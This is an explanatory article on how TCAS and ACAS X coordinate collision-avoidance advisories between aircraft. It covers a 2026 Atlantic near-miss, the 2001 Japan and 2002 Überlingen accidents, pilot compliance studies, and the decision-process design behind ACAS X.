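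The FAA's version is probably accurate for TCAS, because its booklet goes through the sequence case by case, while Katz and colleagues summarise two systems in a few sentences. A rule that made one unit wait for the other would also waste time whenever the aircraft with the lower address was slower to detect the threat. Katz and colleagues' summary is partly right about TCAS, since the aircraft with the lower address prevails in a tie and controls later reversals.

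### The Atlantic encounter of 10 July 2026

In an encounter closely resembling the head-on example, an Iberia Airbus A321XLR flying from Recife to Madrid met an Air Europa Boeing 787-9 flying from Madrid to São Paulo at about 01:23 UTC on 10 July 2026. They were on the same airway at 36,000 feet, about 70 nautical miles off Western Sahara. It was dark, as Aero Corner's *Iberia and Air Europa Jets Take Evasive Action in Head-On Atlantic Near-Miss* notes, so neither crew could easily have judged the other's path by eye.

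Haász (2026), in *Két spanyol utasszállító repülő azonos magasságon repült egymással szemben az Atlanti-óceán felett*, reports that both aircraft were cleared for 36,000 feet. Southbound flights normally use that level on this stretch, and northbound flights use odd levels such as 35,000 or 37,000 feet. Spain's accident investigation authority, CIAIAC, has opened an inquiry into how both aircraft were cleared for the same level. A controllers' union, SPICA, made the encounter public a week later and used it to call for stronger analysis of operational safety, according to La Voz de Lanzarote's *Un sistema anticolisión evitó un incidente entre dos aviones cerca de Canarias* (2026).

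TCAS instructed the Airbus crew to descend and the Boeing crew to climb. FlyMag's *Opposite-Direction Conflict at FL360 Triggers Dual TCAS Advisories Over Atlantic* describes the advisories as coordinated. The Airbus descended 500 feet and the Boeing climbed 400, so they passed 900 feet apart vertically.

That is much less than the 1,420 feet in the table, which assumes that both crews hold 1,500 feet per minute until the aircraft pass. In practice, two crews who respond on time reach the required 600 feet after about 18 seconds, and TCAS then tells them to level off. If they take between 2.5 and 5 seconds to react and another 3 to stop climbing or descending, they end up roughly 800 to 930 feet apart. The reported 900 feet is therefore about what the model predicts for two crews who obey, but the investigation will have to establish the exact timing of the advisories.

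Haász credits TCAS with preventing a disaster but does not say how far apart the aircraft were horizontally, which also affects whether they would have collided. Crews on oceanic routes may deliberately fly a mile or two to the right of the airway's centre line, so two aircraft on the same airway may not be on the same line. Even so, controllers had assigned both aircraft the same level in opposite directions, and the advisories created the vertical separation between them when they crossed.

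### Pairing turns

When two aircraft avoid each other by changing altitude, one should always climb and the other descend, but the correct pair of turns depends on how they are approaching each other.

- When two aircraft meet head-on, both should turn the same way from their own pilots' point of view. If one is flying north and the other south, two right turns take them east and west. A right turn by one and a left turn by the other would take both to the same side.
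- When one aircraft is overtaking another on the same heading, they should turn in opposite directions. Two right turns would take both to the same side.
- When their paths cross at an angle, Katz and colleagues say that the best pairing is less clear.

A simplified calculation shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose that two aircraft with speeds v₁ and v₂ are on an exact collision course, that the angle between their headings is θ, and that each makes a gentle turn that moves it a distance d to one side by the time they would have collided. Their relative speed is w. The distance by which they miss is then approximately:

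- both turn the same way: d × (v₁ + v₂) × (1 − cos θ) / w
- they turn opposite ways: d × |v₁ − v₂| × (1 + cos θ) / w

For speeds of 480 and 360 knots, the formulas give these miss distances, as multiples of d:

| Angle between headings | Both turn the same way | They turn opposite ways |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (overtaking) | 0 | 2.0 |
| 30° | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 41° | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 90° | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| 180° (head-on) | 2.0 | 0 |

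The best pairing changes at about 41 degrees, though this angle depends on the speeds. Near that angle, neither pairing gains much. If the aircraft would already miss each other narrowly, the units must also choose between two right turns and two left turns, because one choice increases the miss distance and the other first reduces it to zero.

All this requires good measurements of position and heading, which the TCAS antenna cannot supply. The version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft does advise turns. Its messages are "do not turn left" or "do not turn right", and the leader looks up which one suits the geometry in a separate precomputed table.

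### Three or more aircraft

With three aircraft, opposite directions no longer cover every pair. If A climbs and B descends, C cannot be opposite to both.

The restrictions can still keep the aircraft safely apart, because a unit can obey two restrictions at once. If all three aircraft are level at the same altitude, A sends "do not climb" to C, and B sends C "do not descend". C stays level while A passes above it and B passes below. With the numbers from the head-on example, each vertical gap would be about 710 feet. A fourth aircraft at the same altitude would need a different vertical speed from the others, such as climbing at 2,500 feet per minute above another climbing at 1,500.

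Among three aircraft, the messages between pairs could in principle conflict. If A were to pass above B, B above C, and C above A, each aircraft would be barred from both climbing and descending, and all three would stay level on a collision course. This cannot happen if the units choose one after another and each takes account of every earlier choice, because the choices then form a consistent order from top to bottom.

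Katz and colleagues describe how a TCAS unit combines its own advisories. It first works out the best response to each intruder separately. If only one intruder requires an RA, the pilot receives that RA. If several require RAs in the same direction, the pilot receives the strongest. If the RAs are in different directions, TCAS applies further rules.

ACAS X uses a single method for every combination. It gives each possible advisory a score against each intruder, keeps only the worst score for each advisory, and selects the advisory whose worst score is highest. The following scores are invented to show the effect, with higher numbers meaning greater safety:

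| Advisory | Against intruder A | Against intruder B | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Descend | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Stay level | 5 | 5 | 5 |

ACAS X would choose to stay level. Averaging the scores would favour climbing or descending, at 5.5 each, and so accept a serious risk from one intruder in return for great safety from the other. The worst-score method can also leave the aircraft on its present path when every manoeuvre looks equally bad, as when it can turn left or right but intruders on both sides are equally close.

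### How often both crews receive instructions

Encounters with several threats are very rare. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, examined twelve months of radar recordings for EUROCONTROL, covering more than nine million flight hours in the busiest part of European airspace. At least one aircraft received an RA in 1,084 encounters, about one for every 8,000 flight hours, and none of these encounters involved more than one threat. The true share of RA encounters with several threats is therefore probably below about 0.3 percent.

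Both crews received an RA in 172 encounters, or 16 percent. In the other 912, only one crew did.

Several things can produce a one-sided encounter. The other aircraft may have no TCAS, or its crew may have set it to give TAs only. When a climbing aircraft approaches a level one, the climbing crew usually receives its RA first, and its response may remove the danger before the level aircraft reaches the threshold for its own RA. The study may also have missed some coordinated encounters, because the researchers removed RAs that appeared in only one radar update, and the updates were four seconds apart.

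The 16 percent figure therefore understates how often the messages matter. A unit that has issued an RA against another aircraft with TCAS transmits its restriction every second, even if the other unit has not declared a threat. If the other unit issues its own RA a few seconds later, it must choose a direction compatible with that restriction. In many encounters where only one unit issued an RA, this protection was in place but was not needed.

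In the simulations that Katz and colleagues cite, TCAS reduces collision risk roughly eightfold when one aircraft carries it and about 62-fold when both carry it and both crews respond. Of 1,000 collisions that would happen without TCAS, about 125 would remain in the first case and 16 in the second. The second unit therefore removes nearly the same proportion of the remaining risk as the first removed of the original risk. If the two units chose their instructions independently, they would lose part of this gain whenever they told both crews to climb or both to descend.

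FAA safety studies, which counted near mid-air collisions rather than actual ones, also found that there would be fewer than 10 percent as many with TCAS as without it. The total with TCAS includes some near-collisions that TCAS itself would cause.

The 62-fold estimate depends on both crews following their advisories. In the head-on example, if both crews climb at the same rate, the vertical separation is again zero, even though one was instructed to descend.

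## What happens when pilots do not follow the advisory

A crew complies with an RA when it moves the aircraft in the advised direction promptly and strongly enough. For a "climb" advisory in level flight, that means starting the standard climb within five seconds and holding it until the advisory changes.

The consequences depend on how a crew falls short. In the head-on example at 35,000 feet, a standard manoeuvre moves each aircraft about 710 feet before they pass. Suppose that crew A climbs as advised, and crew B has received "descend":

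| Crew B's response | What aircraft B does | Vertical separation (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Descends at 1,500 feet per minute | about 1,420 |
| Weak | Descends at 500 feet per minute | about 950 |
| None | Stays level | about 710 |
| Opposite | Climbs at 1,500 feet per minute | 0 |
| Excessive | Descends at 3,000 feet per minute | about 2,050 |

If one crew ignores its advisory, the separation is halved, and if it does the opposite of what the advisory says, there is no separation. If aircraft B's crew responds too strongly, the two aircraft end up farther apart than necessary, but aircraft B descends through the next flight level, 1,000 feet below, where a third aircraft may be flying.

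Twice within a year and a half, one airliner's crew did the opposite while the other crew obeyed.

### Japan, 31 January 2001

A Japan Airlines Boeing 747 with 427 people on board was climbing out of Tokyo towards Okinawa, while a DC-10 of the same airline was level at 37,000 feet on its way from Busan to Tokyo's Narita airport. According to Aviation Safety Network, a trainee controller cleared the 747 at 15:46 to climb to 39,000 feet, and two minutes later the DC-10 reported that it was at 37,000 feet. At 15:54 the controller noticed that their paths crossed. The controller should have told the DC-10 to descend, but told the 747 to descend instead.

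The 747's crew stopped climbing and began descending. TCAS then advised the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The DC-10's crew obeyed, but the 747's captain kept descending. Tokyo Weekender's *On this Day in Japan* quotes his statement to investigators, in which he said he saw the DC-10 at his own altitude and thought climbing was more dangerous because the engines were producing too little thrust and the aircraft might stall. He pitched down further, and both aircraft were then descending towards the same point.

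The 747 passed just below the DC-10. To the 747's captain, the DC-10 seemed to fill the right front window, and he estimated the gap at 10 metres. Investigators later put it at 20 to 60 metres vertically and 105 to 165 metres horizontally. The Japan Times' *JAL near collision report released* (2001) reported that 88 passengers and 12 crew members on the 747 were hurt.

Accounts differ on who prevented the collision. The online safety library SKYbrary, in *B747/DC10, Japan Airlines, Suruga Bay Japan, 2001*, credits the 747's crew, but Fullbrook (2002) credits the DC-10's pilot. Either way, a pilot had to avoid the other aircraft by eye, in daylight, because the advisories no longer separated the two planes.

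### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

Seventeen months later, on a dark night over southern Germany, a cargo Boeing 757 with two pilots and a Russian Tupolev 154 with 69 people on board approached each other at right angles, both at 36,000 feet. In *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed what followed using the cockpit voice recorders, the flight data and the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS unit.

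A single controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. His colleague had gone to rest, a practice management had tolerated for years. Technicians working on the computers had disabled the visual warning of converging flights and the direct telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried eleven times to phone him. He was busy at the neighbouring workstation with a delayed Airbus.

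| Seconds before collision | Boeing 757 | Tupolev 154 | Zurich controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | "Traffic, traffic" | "Traffic, traffic" | |
| 43 | | The instructor in command asks for a descent while the controller is speaking | Begins telling the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | "Descend, descend" | "Climb, climb"; the pilot pushes the nose down | Finishes the instruction |
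| 33 | Beginning to descend | The copilot points out that TCAS advises a climb; the instructor answers, "He is guiding us down" | |
| 30 | | The pilot pulls back, and the descent stops steepening | |
| 29 | | Acknowledges the order | Repeats the order, then reports traffic to the right; the Boeing is to the left |
| 27 | | The pilot pushes forward again, and the descent soon exceeds 2,000 feet per minute | |
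| 22 | "Increase descent" | | |
| 13 | Reports its TCAS descent by radio | | Does not hear the report, because the Airbus is calling |
| 8 | | "Increase climb"; the Tupolev continues down | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | |

All 71 people aboard the two aircraft died. The advisories were compatible. The Boeing was about 50 feet lower, so TCAS sent it down and the Tupolev up. EUROCONTROL specialists simulated the encounter and found that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed their first advisories accurately.

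The BFU concluded that the controller's order would also have prevented the collision if TCAS had not intervened. The Boeing lost about 1,100 feet between its advisory and the impact, so if it had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed roughly that far beneath it. Either plan would have been safe if both crews had followed it, but the Boeing crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev crew followed the controller.

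The Boeing crew's obedience made things worse because an instruction to descend is safe only if the other aircraft does not also descend. The Boeing's pilots could not tell from their advisory that the Tupolev's crew was disobeying. When the separation did not grow, their unit advised a faster descent, and the difference in altitude shrank as they complied.

The Boeing's pilots had practised RAs in a simulator. The Tupolev's crew had theory lessons and practical training on the ground but no simulator training, and according to the airline had never experienced a TCAS event in flight. The copilot who noticed the contradiction sat behind the captain and had no official function on the flight.

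The BFU's appendices, *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*, include statements from Russia and Switzerland, which disagreed with parts of the account. Russia argued that the Tupolev's crew could not follow the advisory because the plane was already at 35,500 feet when the controller reported traffic above it. That may explain why the crew kept descending, but the climb advisory had come about 16 seconds earlier, when the Tupolev was still at 36,000 feet. Russia also argued that the Boeing's crew heard the controller's orders on the shared frequency and could have avoided the collision. Switzerland pointed out that the Tupolev descended through its assigned level of 35,000 feet at about 1,900 feet per minute.

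### Why an RA overrides a controller's instruction

A pilot who receives an RA that contradicts the controller must follow the RA. SKYbrary's *TCAS RA Survey* gives the general rule from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) that pilots must follow every RA unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The crew reports the manoeuvre by radio, and the controller must then not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew returns to its clearance.

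The Zurich recordings show why a TCAS advisory takes priority over a controller's instruction. The controller's radar picture updated every 12 seconds, whereas TCAS updates its tracks about once a second. When he told the Tupolev's crew about traffic at 36,000 feet, the Boeing had already descended to about 35,600, and his screen did not clearly show its descent until eight seconds before the collision. He also received no automatic notice of the advisories, because the link that would have sent them to the ground was not yet in use. A controller in that position can unknowingly contradict one of two coordinated advisories.

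In 2002 the documents were less clear. ICAO's operating procedures allowed pilots to use their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. A warning against manoeuvring opposite to an RA appeared in a technical annex, where pilots were less likely to read it. The Tupolev's flight manual ranked controllers' instructions among the most important means of avoiding a collision and called TCAS an additional instrument, but elsewhere it prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to an advisory. European guidance from 1998 told pilots to follow the RA when it contradicted a controller's instruction, but the guidance did not bind either airline.

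Japan's investigators asked ICAO in July 2002 to give advisories precedence over controllers' instructions, and the BFU made a similar recommendation three months later. ICAO amended its rules in November 2003, according to FindZebra's *2001 Japan Airlines Mid-Air Incident*.

In 2000, Germany's published flight procedures already prohibited a pilot who decided not to follow an RA from manoeuvring in the opposite direction, because TCAS may have coordinated with the other aircraft without the pilot's knowledge.

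The problem continued after the new rule. On 10 June 2011, a Hahn Air business jet and a Germanwings Airbus received coordinated RAs over Switzerland after a controller's error. The business jet's two pilots, both managers at their company, had a "climb" advisory but followed a controller's clearance to descend. The aircraft passed 0.6 nautical miles apart horizontally and 50 feet vertically, and neither crew saw the other aircraft. Investigators found no explanation for the pilots' choice.

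### Reversals and the vertical chase

TCAS can respond to a disobedient crew by swapping the two directions, a change called a reversal. If the aircraft that should climb is descending, the other aircraft can climb instead. The software at Überlingen, version 7.0, could do this, but only when the encounter met four conditions:

- The new direction had to promise more separation at the closest point of approach than the old one, and more than 100 feet.
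- The aircraft that was to climb had to be more than 100 feet above the other already, or more than 100 feet below it if it was to descend.
- At least nine seconds had to have passed since the first RA.
- At least four seconds had to remain before the predicted collision.

The designers limited reversals because frequent ones would have reduced pilots' trust in the system. But the conditions they set for a reversal are not met when two aircraft climb or descend together at similar speeds. Neither gets 100 feet ahead of the other vertically, so the unit strengthens its advisory instead of reversing it. The crew that obeys ends up chasing the one that does not, which engineers call a vertical chase. At Überlingen, the aircraft were less than 100 feet apart in altitude eight seconds before they collided, and both were descending at nearly the same rate.

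SKYbrary's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2022) describes the fix in the newer software, which checks whether each aircraft in a coordinated encounter is responding correctly. If one is not, the one that is complying receives a reversed advisory. If the intruder has no TCAS, the unit reverses its advisory when both aircraft are moving in the same vertical direction.

A rough calculation shows how much separation a reversal can produce. Suppose that two aircraft are descending side by side at 1,500 feet per minute with 20 seconds left. One crew receives "climb, climb now", reacts in 2.5 seconds and accelerates upwards at ¼ g. Its aircraft takes 6.25 seconds to change from descending to climbing at 1,500 feet per minute, during which the two aircraft separate by about 160 feet. They then move apart at 50 feet per second for the remaining 11.25 seconds, adding about 560 feet. The total is roughly 720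 feet, as much as one aircraft gains in 35 seconds by climbing away from a level one. The other crew's disobedience now helps, because its aircraft is still descending while the first climbs.

Engineers had developed a change to the reversal logic, known as CP 112, before the Überlingen accident. In EUROCONTROL's simulation, it produced a reversal that would have separated the aircraft sufficiently if the Boeing's crew had followed it. A reversal would also have given the Tupolev's crew a "descend" advisory, matching the controller's instruction and what the pilots were already doing.

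A crew that disobeys its advisory may change its mind. If the obedient aircraft reverses to a climb just as the other crew begins the climb it was advised to make, both go up. The Tupolev's pilot wavered, pulling the nose up six seconds after the climb advisory before pushing it down again. This is why TCAS allows only one geometry-based reversal in a coordinated encounter. The limit prevents the two units from switching back and forth, but it also means that a wrong reversal cannot be undone. At Überlingen, the decision to reverse would have belonged to the Tupolev's unit, which had the lower Mode S address.

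A reversal worked as intended on 20 November 2011, when two Boeing 757s came too close after a controller misread altitude labels on the radar screen. The Finnair crew received a "climb" advisory but continued to descend, later reporting that it had kept the other aircraft in sight. The Thomas Cook crew was correctly descending when its TCAS reversed the advisory to a climb.

### From "adjust vertical speed" to "level off"

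Some pilots obeyed the wrong instruction because the wording was unclear. In version 7.0, the call "adjust vertical speed, adjust" could mean that the pilot should stop climbing, or climb at no more than 500, 1,000 or 2,000 feet per minute. The same words covered the four equivalent limits on descending. Only the coloured bands on the vertical speed display showed which of the eight instructions applied.

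Version 7.1 replaced all eight with "level off, level off", which requires the pilot to bring the vertical speed to zero promptly, without waiting for the next standard flight level. The new command is less precise, but it has only one meaning.

### How often pilots comply

In the EUROCONTROL radar study, Michalski and Drozdowski assessed how crews responded to 1,176 first RAs that lasted at least eight seconds. They left out 144 RAs that only ruled out certain vertical speeds, because the radar messages did not include those limits.

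The study measured compliance in two ways. Method A follows industry guidance and compares the aircraft's vertical speed after eight seconds with the speed that the resolution advisory (RA) requires. Method B calculates the vertical speed a pilot could have reached by then with the standard reaction time and acceleration, and allows a tolerance of 300 feet per minute for errors in the radar data. It also distinguishes a weak response from no response.

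| Response after 8 seconds | Method A: required speed only | Method B: allowing for reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| No response | No separate category | 9% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 4% | 4% |

Methods A and B differ most on opposite responses, and Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that Method A counts too many. Most RAs in the study were "level off" advisories, and the aircraft receiving them were climbing or descending at more than 2,100 feet per minute on average. If a pilot climbing at 2,100 feet per minute responds exactly as the TCAS designers assume, the aircraft is still climbing at about 650 feet per minute after five seconds of reaction time and three of acceleration. Method A can classify that remaining climb as an opposite response, while Method B accounts for the pilot having reduced the climb as quickly as expected.

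The timing supports this explanation. For "level off" advisories to climbing aircraft, the share of responses that Method A classed as opposite fell from 42 percent after eight seconds to 22 percent after twelve and 14 percent after sixteen. Many of these pilots were slow to finish levelling off but had not gone the wrong way. Michalski and Drozdowski would still need recordings from the aircraft to confirm this.

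Method B's more favourable average depends heavily on "level off" advisories, which crews followed in 62 to 69 percent of cases. Many of these aircraft were about to level off anyway, so the autopilot may account for some of the compliance. Compliance was much lower when an RA required a real climb or descent, with crews following 30 percent of "climb" and 34 percent of "descend" advisories after eight seconds. The study's conclusion puts the maximum at 33 percent, slightly below the figure in its own table. In about a quarter of these cases, the crew did not respond or went the wrong way.

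Aircraft in level flight complied least often. Of 38 that received "climb" or "descend", two followed it and 24 showed no response. These crews had to start a climb or descent, whereas a crew already climbing at 1,000 feet per minute needed only a small change to count as complying with a "climb" RA. The study concludes that compliance is better when the RA matches the direction the aircraft is already moving, but this holds only for "climb" RAs. Crews told to descend complied slightly more often when they were climbing than when they were already descending.

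A weak or missing response does not always matter, because many RAs end quickly. Of the 148 "climb" advisories, 57 were over within twelve seconds. In the closer encounters, however, crews who followed a "descend" advisory passed an average of 393 feet above or below the other aircraft, compared with 250 feet for crews who did not respond. The groups contained only five and nine encounters, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

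The repair in version 7.1 also depends on pilots complying. The study recorded only five reversals that came directly after a first RA and lasted at least eight seconds, and crews followed two of them. Five cases are too few to establish a rate, but the reversal is meant for encounters in which one crew has already failed to comply, so a second failure leaves very little protection.

Some crews never receive an advisory to follow. In a 14-day sample of about 122,000 airline flights, 0.6 percent flew for at least five minutes above 10,000 feet with TCAS set to traffic advisories only, probably mostly because the crew had selected the wrong mode. A further 1.4 percent had no working TCAS. Most European countries allow an aircraft to fly for up to ten days with a broken unit, and Germany allows three. Another aircraft's TCAS can still give its own crew an RA to avoid such a flight, but it cannot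 coordinate that RA with the other aircraft.

### Why pilots do not comply

Radar shows what an aircraft did but not why, so the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, and EUROCONTROL surveyed 3,800 pilots at the end of 2016. *TCAS RA not followed*, by Blajev and Drozdowski, reports that just over a third had received an RA in the previous five years, and that 15 percent of those had failed to follow one. Allowing for pilots who had received several, the researchers estimated that crews do not follow about 11 percent of RAs.

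The most common reason for not following a resolution advisory (RA), given in 45 percent of cases, was that the pilot had seen the other aircraft or was avoiding it by eye. Another 15 percent said the RA ended before they could respond, and 11 percent said they were close to the ground. Only 5 percent said they did not trust TCAS.

SKYbrary classifies about 38 percent of the reasons for not following an RA as legitimate, including proximity to the ground, very short RAs and closely spaced runways. Seeing the other aircraft is not among them, since a pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft and cannot see which advisory the other crew has received. The Finnair crew in 2011 had the other 757 in sight, but its continued descent put the two aircraft into conflict until the reversal.

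The survey's 11 percent is far below the 45 percent of RAs that crews failed to fly correctly under Method B. Most of the gap comes from weak responses. Among pilots who admitted not following an RA, 35 percent said they had manoeuvred too gently, which amounts to about 4 percent of all RAs. The radar study found weak responses to 31 percent of RAs. A pilot who starts the right manoeuvre but flies it too gently probably remembers complying. Pilots may also have been reluctant to report mistakes, and those who answered a voluntary survey may not be typical.

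The two sources also differ on altitude. In the survey, 46 percent of the cases in which pilots did not or could not follow an RA happened below 3,000 feet, where other aircraft are easier to see. But Method A found that crews above 29,000 feet correctly followed only 4 of 28 "climb" advisories. Visual contact may explain many deliberate refusals, but it cannot easily explain why so many crews at cruising altitude responded slowly or weakly.

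### Training, feedback and autopilots

Pilots mostly encounter RAs in simulators, where an instructor often announces that one is coming. Among the pilots surveyed who had followed their RA, 46 percent had been told in training when to expect one, compared with 58 percent of those who had not followed it or could not. The groups may have differed in other ways, so this does not prove that surprise improves training, but it fits the finding that crews often react late. Pilots also practise unusual advisories less, and only about 30 percent of training covers crossing climbs and descents, in which the aircraft passes through the intruder's altitude.

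Airlines can also use the flight data that aircraft already record, which show how quickly a crew responded and what vertical speed it reached. An airline can then tell pilots when a response they thought correct was too weak. Michalski and Drozdowski recommend this monitoring, and note that, for commercial and legal reasons, researchers seldom get access to the data.

Equipment that flies the RA or guides the pilot through it is the only safeguard Blajev and Drozdowski identified that reduces the consequences when pilots do not follow an RA correctly. A flight director displays the nose position that will produce the required vertical speed, and the pilot follows it by hand. An autopilot with an RA mode flies the manoeuvre without the five seconds a pilot needs to recover from surprise, and it can hold the advised vertical speed without overshooting.

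If an inattentive or hesitant crew does nothing, an aircraft with a conventional autopilot stays on a collision course, while one whose autopilot has an RA mode follows the advisory. In the survey, 46 percent of pilots who had not followed an RA said that they had made no manoeuvre. Some had decided against one after seeing the other aircraft, however, and a pilot who is sure of that decision can disconnect the autopilot. The RA mode would not have stopped the Tupolev's crew from obeying the controller unless they had left the autopilot engaged.

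The radar study does not show whether the technology improves compliance in service. Airbus offers an RA mode, and the study found no clear difference between Airbus and Boeing aircraft, but it did not separate the aircraft that had the mode from those that did not.

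## ACAS X, the successor built from a model of uncertain behaviour

TCAS projects the current paths of both aircraft in straight lines and assumes the pilot starts to respond after five seconds. Its engineers wrote further rules for behaviour that departs from these assumptions. The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), a family of successors to TCAS, replaces most of those rules with a large table of numbers. A computer calculates the table on the ground from a statistical model of how aircraft and pilots behave and a list of outcomes to avoid, each with a penalty. In flight, the equipment looks up the advisory with the lowest expected penalty.

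### Why the rules became hard to change

The change to the reversal logic after Überlingen dealt with one kind of encounter. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) argue in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* that making TCAS generally robust would take a different design. Nuisance alerts were also hard to remove without changing how TCAS handled real conflicts. In more than four years of US monitoring data, 51 percent of RAs came from aircraft deliberately passing 500 feet apart vertically in visual conditions, and 12 percent came from approaches to parallel runways.

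The rules also assume the radio measurements of the 1980s. Many aircraft now broadcast their satellite-derived position through ADS-B, but TCAS uses these broadcasts only to follow distant traffic and switches to its own measurements well before issuing an RA. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes the TCAS logic as difficult to modify and poorly suited to new sources of data.

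Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011), in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, weighed every path an aircraft might take by its probability. TCAS predicts a single path, which leaves out unlikely events that can end in a collision. A system that prepared for the worst case would alert constantly, because almost any nearby aircraft could swerve into one's path. Weighing every path takes far more computing, but nearly all of it can be done before the flight.

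### The encounter as a decision process

A Markov decision process is a mathematical description of a series of decisions whose results are partly random. It has four parts, and the 2011 prototype filled them in as follows:

- The state describes the situation. It consists of the intruder's altitude relative to one's own aircraft, the vertical speeds of both, the previous advisory, and the time left until the aircraft lose horizontal separation.
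- The actions are to issue no advisory, to advise a climb or descent at 1,500 feet per minute, or to reverse or strengthen an earlier advisory.
- The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, one second later. The intruder accelerates up or down at random, following a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 3 feet per second squared, about a tenth of the acceleration of gravity.
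- The costs express what the designers want to avoid. A near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, costs 1. Issuing an alert costs 0.01, reversing it 0.01 and strengthening it 0.009. Each second without an advisory earns back 0.0001, so that advisories end once the danger has passed.

"Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. The state therefore has to include the previous advisory, because a pilot who received "climb" three seconds ago will soon pull up, unlike one at the same altitude and vertical speed who received no advisory. The prototype's state also included the number of seconds left until the pilot's response.

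Altitude and speed vary continuously, so the designers divided them into steps of 100 feet and 250 feet per minute. The grid has 8.7 million states.

Only the relative sizes of the costs matter. With these values, an alert is worth issuing if it lowers the probability of a near-collision by more than about one percentage point. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos chose the values somewhat arbitrarily, then varied the cost of an alert from zero to one. The resulting systems ranged from one that nearly always alerts to one that rarely does.

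### Working backwards from the collision

The calculation starts at the moment when the aircraft would meet, because the costs there are known, and moves back one second at a time. This method, called dynamic programming, dates from the 1950s. Let J_k(s, a) be the expected total cost of taking action a in state s with k seconds left, and the best available action in every second after that. Then:

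J_k(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) × min J_{k−1}(s′, a′)

C(s, a) is the immediate cost of the action, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that it leads to state s′. The sum is over all possible next states, and the minimum is over the actions a′ available in each.

A much simplified example shows the procedure. Suppose two aircraft collide if they are at the same altitude when the time runs out. Without an advisory, the aircraft's height relative to the intruder stays the same with probability 0.6, and rises or falls by 100 feet with probability 0.2 each. With a "climb" advisory, it rises by 100 feet with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays the same. With "descend", it falls by 100 feet with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays the same. The penalty is 1 for a collision and 0.01 for each second of advisory.

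| Own height relative to intruder | 1 second left, no advisory | 1 second left, climb | 2 seconds left, no advisory | 2 seconds left, climb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 0.600 | 0.210 | 0.130 | 0.060 |
| 100 feet above | 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.048 | 0.012 |
| 200 feet above | 0 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.010 |

With one second left and no advisory, two level aircraft collide with probability 0.6, so the cost is 0.6. A climb advisory fails with probability 0.2 and adds 0.01 for being issued, so its cost is 0.21. The columns for two seconds use the lowest cost at each separation from the one-second columns. Without an advisory, two level aircraft stay level with probability 0.6, where the lowest cost is 0.21. Otherwise they end up 100 feet apart, where the lowest cost is 0.01. The total is 0.6 × 0.21 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.13. At 200 feet, issuing no advisory has the lowest cost.

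The computer calculates each column from only the one before it, so it never has to list the possible paths. Kochenderfer and colleagues note that the real problem has more possible paths than there are particles in the universe, but the calculation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes.

### Reading the table in flight

The equipment does not know the state exactly. Its tracking software supplies a set of possible states with a probability for each, and the lookup averages their costs using those probabilities. In the simplified example, suppose that two seconds remain and the aircraft is 200 feet above the intruder with probability 0.7 and level with it with probability 0.3. A system that used only the likelier position would issue no advisory. The averages are:

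- no advisory: 0.7 × 0.002 + 0.3 × 0.130 = 0.040
- climb: 0.7 × 0.010 + 0.3 × 0.060 = 0.025

The lookup therefore selects "climb". With good measurements the same table would give no alert, so better sensors reduce unnecessary advisories without a change to the logic.

This averaging is an approximation that assumes all uncertainty will disappear after the next second, so it does not account for the benefit of actions that would improve the measurements. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos note that it works poorly in problems where such actions matter. This is less of a concern in collision avoidance, because a pilot climbs to get out of the way and seldom learns much more about the intruder by doing so.

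The time left before the aircraft lose horizontal separation is also uncertain, because either may turn. A separate table gives the probability that this will happen in one second, two seconds and so on up to about 40, or not within that time. The lookup weights the vertical costs by those probabilities. An intruder that will probably pass to one side therefore gets less weight, whereas the TCAS range test treats it as if it were on a collision course. Splitting the problem this way also cut the storage from more than a terabyte to 500 megabytes.

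Some requirements are easier to add during the lookup than to build into the table. If the aircraft is close to the ground, the software adds a penalty to "descend". Coordination works the same way. When the other aircraft has sent "do not climb", the software adds a very large penalty to every upward advisory, so the advisory with the lowest penalty is a compatible one. ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, uses the same messages and the same set of vertical advisories as TCAS, because the two systems will be in use together for many years.

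### Advisories that look odd

Some of the table's choices surprised engineers who had worked on TCAS for years. When two aircraft are level at nearly the same altitude and still far apart, the best action is often to wait, because small changes in vertical speed will probably carry one above the other, and an immediate advisory may send an aircraft the wrong way. TCAS would issue an RA as soon as the aircraft met its thresholds.

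An alert has a cost of 0.01. If there is a 60 percent chance that no alert will be necessary after five more seconds, waiting has an expected alert cost of 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004. Waiting is therefore the better choice as long as the delay raises the probability of a near-collision by less than 0.006. As the aircraft get closer, the added risk grows until the system issues the advisory.

In other cases the table advises a climb even though the intruder is above. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, towards a level intruder 100 feet higher, with ten seconds left. If the advisory is "descend", the aircraft climbs another 125 feet before the pilot responds and needs three more seconds to stop climbing. It ends up about 50 feet above the intruder, which counts as a near-collision. If it keeps climbing, it passes 150 feet above.

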